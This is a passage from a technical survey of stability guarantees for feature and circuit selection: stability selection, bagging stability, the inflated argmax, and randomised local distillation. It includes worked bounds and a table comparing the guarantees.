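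1. Assume that an irrelevant variable has at most an average chance of selection on one half, here $50/1{,}000 = 0.05$. The halves share no data, so the chance that both select it is at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.
2. To appear in 90% of all runs, a variable can be missing from at most 10% of them. Both halves must therefore have selected it in at least 80% of the splits.
3. By Markov's inequality, a share that averages 0.0025 reaches 0.8 with probability at most $0.0025/0.8 \approx 0.0031$.
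4. With at most 1,000 irrelevant variables, the expected number that pass is at most 3.1.

This guarantee depends on assumptions that a certificate does not need. The examples must be independent draws from one population. The irrelevant variables must be *exchangeable*, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probabilities of selection, and the algorithm must be no worse than random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability may fail on real data, although the bound held up well in their experiments.

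One example used data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples, with the values of all but six genes shuffled so that those genes carried no information. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data), selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. With randomised penalties as well, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one.

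Shah and Samworth drop the exchangeability and guessing assumptions, and their bound holds for any number of splits, even one. But they count a different kind of error, which is keeping variables whose chance of selection on half the data is at most $\theta$. They prove that the expected number of these variables kept is at most $\theta/(2\tau-1)$ times the expected number that a single run selects. With $\theta = 0.05$ and a threshold of $\tau = 0.9$, this factor is one sixteenth.

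The bound can be tighter if, for each variable, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 splits, the limit then falls from 3.1 to about 1.1. Shah and Samworth found in simulations that such distributions were typical.

However, an irrelevant variable that the algorithm selects on almost every half has a high selection probability, so Shah and Samworth's bound does not count it as an error. The earlier bound does, but such a variable probably violates its exchangeability assumption. Neither bound therefore protects against a feature that is stable but spurious. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses irrelevant variables that are correlated with relevant ones by adding random noise to the data at several levels. Its error bound extends Shah and Samworth's and still requires independent examples.

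The original bound is useful for circuits only when they are small. For an algorithm that keeps 30% of 3,840 neurons, or 1,152, the bound allows 384 false inclusions at a threshold of 0.95. For an algorithm that kept 325 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the bound would be about 4 at a threshold of 0.9. Even then, the researcher would have to assume that irrelevant edges in early and late layers are equally likely to be selected, which seems doubtful. The meaning of "irrelevant" is also less clear for an edge with a tiny effect on the output than for a variable whose true coefficient is zero.

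### What happens on average

A certificate covers the worst possible edit, but a researcher may only want to know what would happen if a typical example were missing. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, answer this for bagging, which trains a model on many random samples of a dataset and averages the predictions. They call an algorithm $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if, for every dataset of $n$ examples and every test input $x$,

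$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \Pr\left[\,\left|\hat f(x) - \hat f^{\setminus i}(x)\right| > \varepsilon\right] \le \delta.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model trained on all the data, $\hat f^{\setminus i}$ is the model trained without example $i$, and the probability is over any random choices in the algorithm. If an example is removed at random, the prediction changes by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. This is an average-case guarantee, like the soft stability rate for feature attributions.

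Their main theorem, in its informal version, concerns any algorithm with bounded outputs, trained on samples of $m$ examples without replacement. With enough samples, the averaged algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable for any pair that satisfies

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \gtrsim \frac1n \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac mn,$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. The theorem assumes nothing about where the data came from, and no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result to several examples at once.

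The theory also covers independent coin flips, as in a circuit certificate, and in that case the constant is easy to find. Removing photograph $i$ has the same effect on a neuron's vote share as forcing its coin to land tails. If the neuron's vote share differs by $d_i$ between subsets with and without the photograph, the removal changes the overall share by $c_i = \rho d_i$. A yes-or-no vote has a variance of at most 1/4, and each coin accounts for a separate part of it, equal to $\rho(1-\rho)d_i^2$. These parts cannot add up to more than the whole, so

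$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2 \le \frac{\rho}{4(1-\rho)}.$$

At 60% deletion, $\rho = 0.4$ and the limit is 1/6. With 50 photographs, the root-mean-square change in the share from removing one is therefore at most 5.8 percentage points. Removing a single photograph could still change the share by 40 points, but at most four of the 50 could each change it by more than 20.

The average-case result covers only the removal of examples from the dataset, so it does not protect against someone adding a malicious one. When a vote share is close to the threshold, a small change in it can also change the decision, which Adrian and colleagues identify as a weakness of stability selection.

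### Returning more than one answer

Their remedy is to let the procedure return several candidates when the vote is close. They bag a method for choosing among a set $M^+$ of candidate models, which gives each candidate $m$ a weight $w_m$, such as its share of the votes. Let $R^\varepsilon_m$ be the set of weightings in which $m$ beats every rival by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. The *inflated argmax* returns every candidate that would be such a clear winner after a small change in the weights:

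$$\operatorname{argmax}^\varepsilon(w) = \left\{m : \operatorname{dist}(w, R^\varepsilon_m) < \varepsilon\right\}.$$

With only two candidates, this means returning both unless the leader is ahead by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$.

The theorem says that, for any dataset of $n$ examples, the set returned from all the data and the set returned after removing one example have at least one candidate in common, except for at most a share $\delta$ of the examples, where

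$$\delta = \frac{|M^+| - 1}{|M^+|\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\rho}{(n-1)(1-\rho)} + \frac{16e^2}{B}\right).$$

$B$ is the number of random samples, and $\rho$ is $m/n$ when each sample contains $m$ of the $n$ examples, drawn without replacement. The user chooses a tolerable $\delta$ and solves for $\varepsilon$. With two candidates, 1,000 examples, samples of half the data, $B = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.25. The procedure then returns both candidates unless one leads by about 18 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from the sampling term, $16e^2/B$, so more samples would reduce it.

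This approach would suit the circuit with two interchangeable routes to a late node, because the inflated argmax could return both complete circuits instead of abstaining on both routes. But it treats each whole circuit as a candidate, and with thousands of edges, two runs rarely return the same circuit. If every candidate's share of the vote is tiny, even circuits that no run returned are within $\varepsilon$ of being a clear winner. The procedure would then return every possible circuit, a result that is perfectly stable but no more informative than always returning the same circuit.

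### Adding noise to the fit

*Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) randomises explanations by adding Gaussian noise to the fitting procedure instead of subsampling. For each new case, a complex "teacher" model guides the fitting of a simple linear "student" model, which gives more weight to training examples with similar predicted outcomes. The student makes the final prediction, so its coefficients describe the model the user relies on, and there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. On car fuel-economy data, the student's squared prediction error was 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the teacher and 10.81 for a single lasso model fitted to all the cars.

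Craig and colleagues refit the student many times with different noise and record how often it selects each feature. For one car, the student selected seven features. Five appeared in more than 90% of refits, while the number of cylinders appeared in 75% and horsepower in 70%. In a study with 17,322 genes, a typical student selected 94, of which about 15 appeared in more than 90% of refits.

They chose not to subsample for two reasons. Each refit would require recomputing the weights and often the teacher's predictions. Subsampling could also change which training examples count as similar, so a feature might drop out because the comparison group had changed.

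Their guarantee concerns a change to one training response, such as the recorded fuel economy of one car, from $y_i$ to $y_i'$. If $P_j$ is the probability that the student selects feature $j$, then

$$\left|P_j(y) - P_j(y')\right| \le \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{C}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}} + \frac{L}{n_{\text{eff}}^{1/4}}\right)\left|y_i - y_i'\right|.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of similar examples, and $L$ limits how fast the teacher's prediction changes with any one response. The constant $C$ depends on limits on the data and has no stated value. The theorem therefore shows how stability improves with more noise or more similar examples but does not give a certified radius.

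The bound applies only to the lasso. It requires that the features be bounded and not nearly redundant, and that the weights not be concentrated on a few examples. It also treats the weights as fixed, although in practice a changed response could alter the teacher and so the weights. The teacher's prediction must vary smoothly with the training responses. A teacher made of decision trees fitted to the same data would probably violate this, because a small change in a response can move a split.

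### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What changes | What the guarantee covers | Worst case or average | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling certificate for a circuit | Up to $r$ examples, added, removed or replaced | Each certified component keeps its majority | Worst case | Fixed model, algorithm and settings |
| Verified circuit, input robustness | Reference inputs, within a small distance | The circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the model's | Worst case | Fixed activations outside the circuit; a network small enough to verify |
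| Verified circuit, patching robustness | Activations outside the circuit | The circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the model's | Worst case | A network small enough to verify |
| Hypothesis tests for circuits | The task examples, or the random circuits used for comparison | A limited chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis | Average | Random examples and a suitable comparison group |
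| Stability selection | The dataset, redrawn from the population | The expected number of irrelevant variables kept | Average | Independent examples; exchangeable irrelevant variables; no worse than guessing |
| Stability selection with paired halves | The dataset, redrawn from the population | The expected number of rarely selected variables kept | Average | Independent examples |
| Bagging | One example, removed at random | The prediction rarely changes by more than $\varepsilon$ | Average over examples, for every dataset | Bounded outputs; enough samples |
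| Bagging with the inflated argmax | One example, removed at random | The old and new sets of candidates usually overlap | Average over examples, for every dataset | None about the data or the base algorithm |
| Randomised local distillation | One training response | The change in each feature's selection probability | Worst case, in proportion to the size of the change | Lasso; fixed weights; a smooth teacher; limits on the features |
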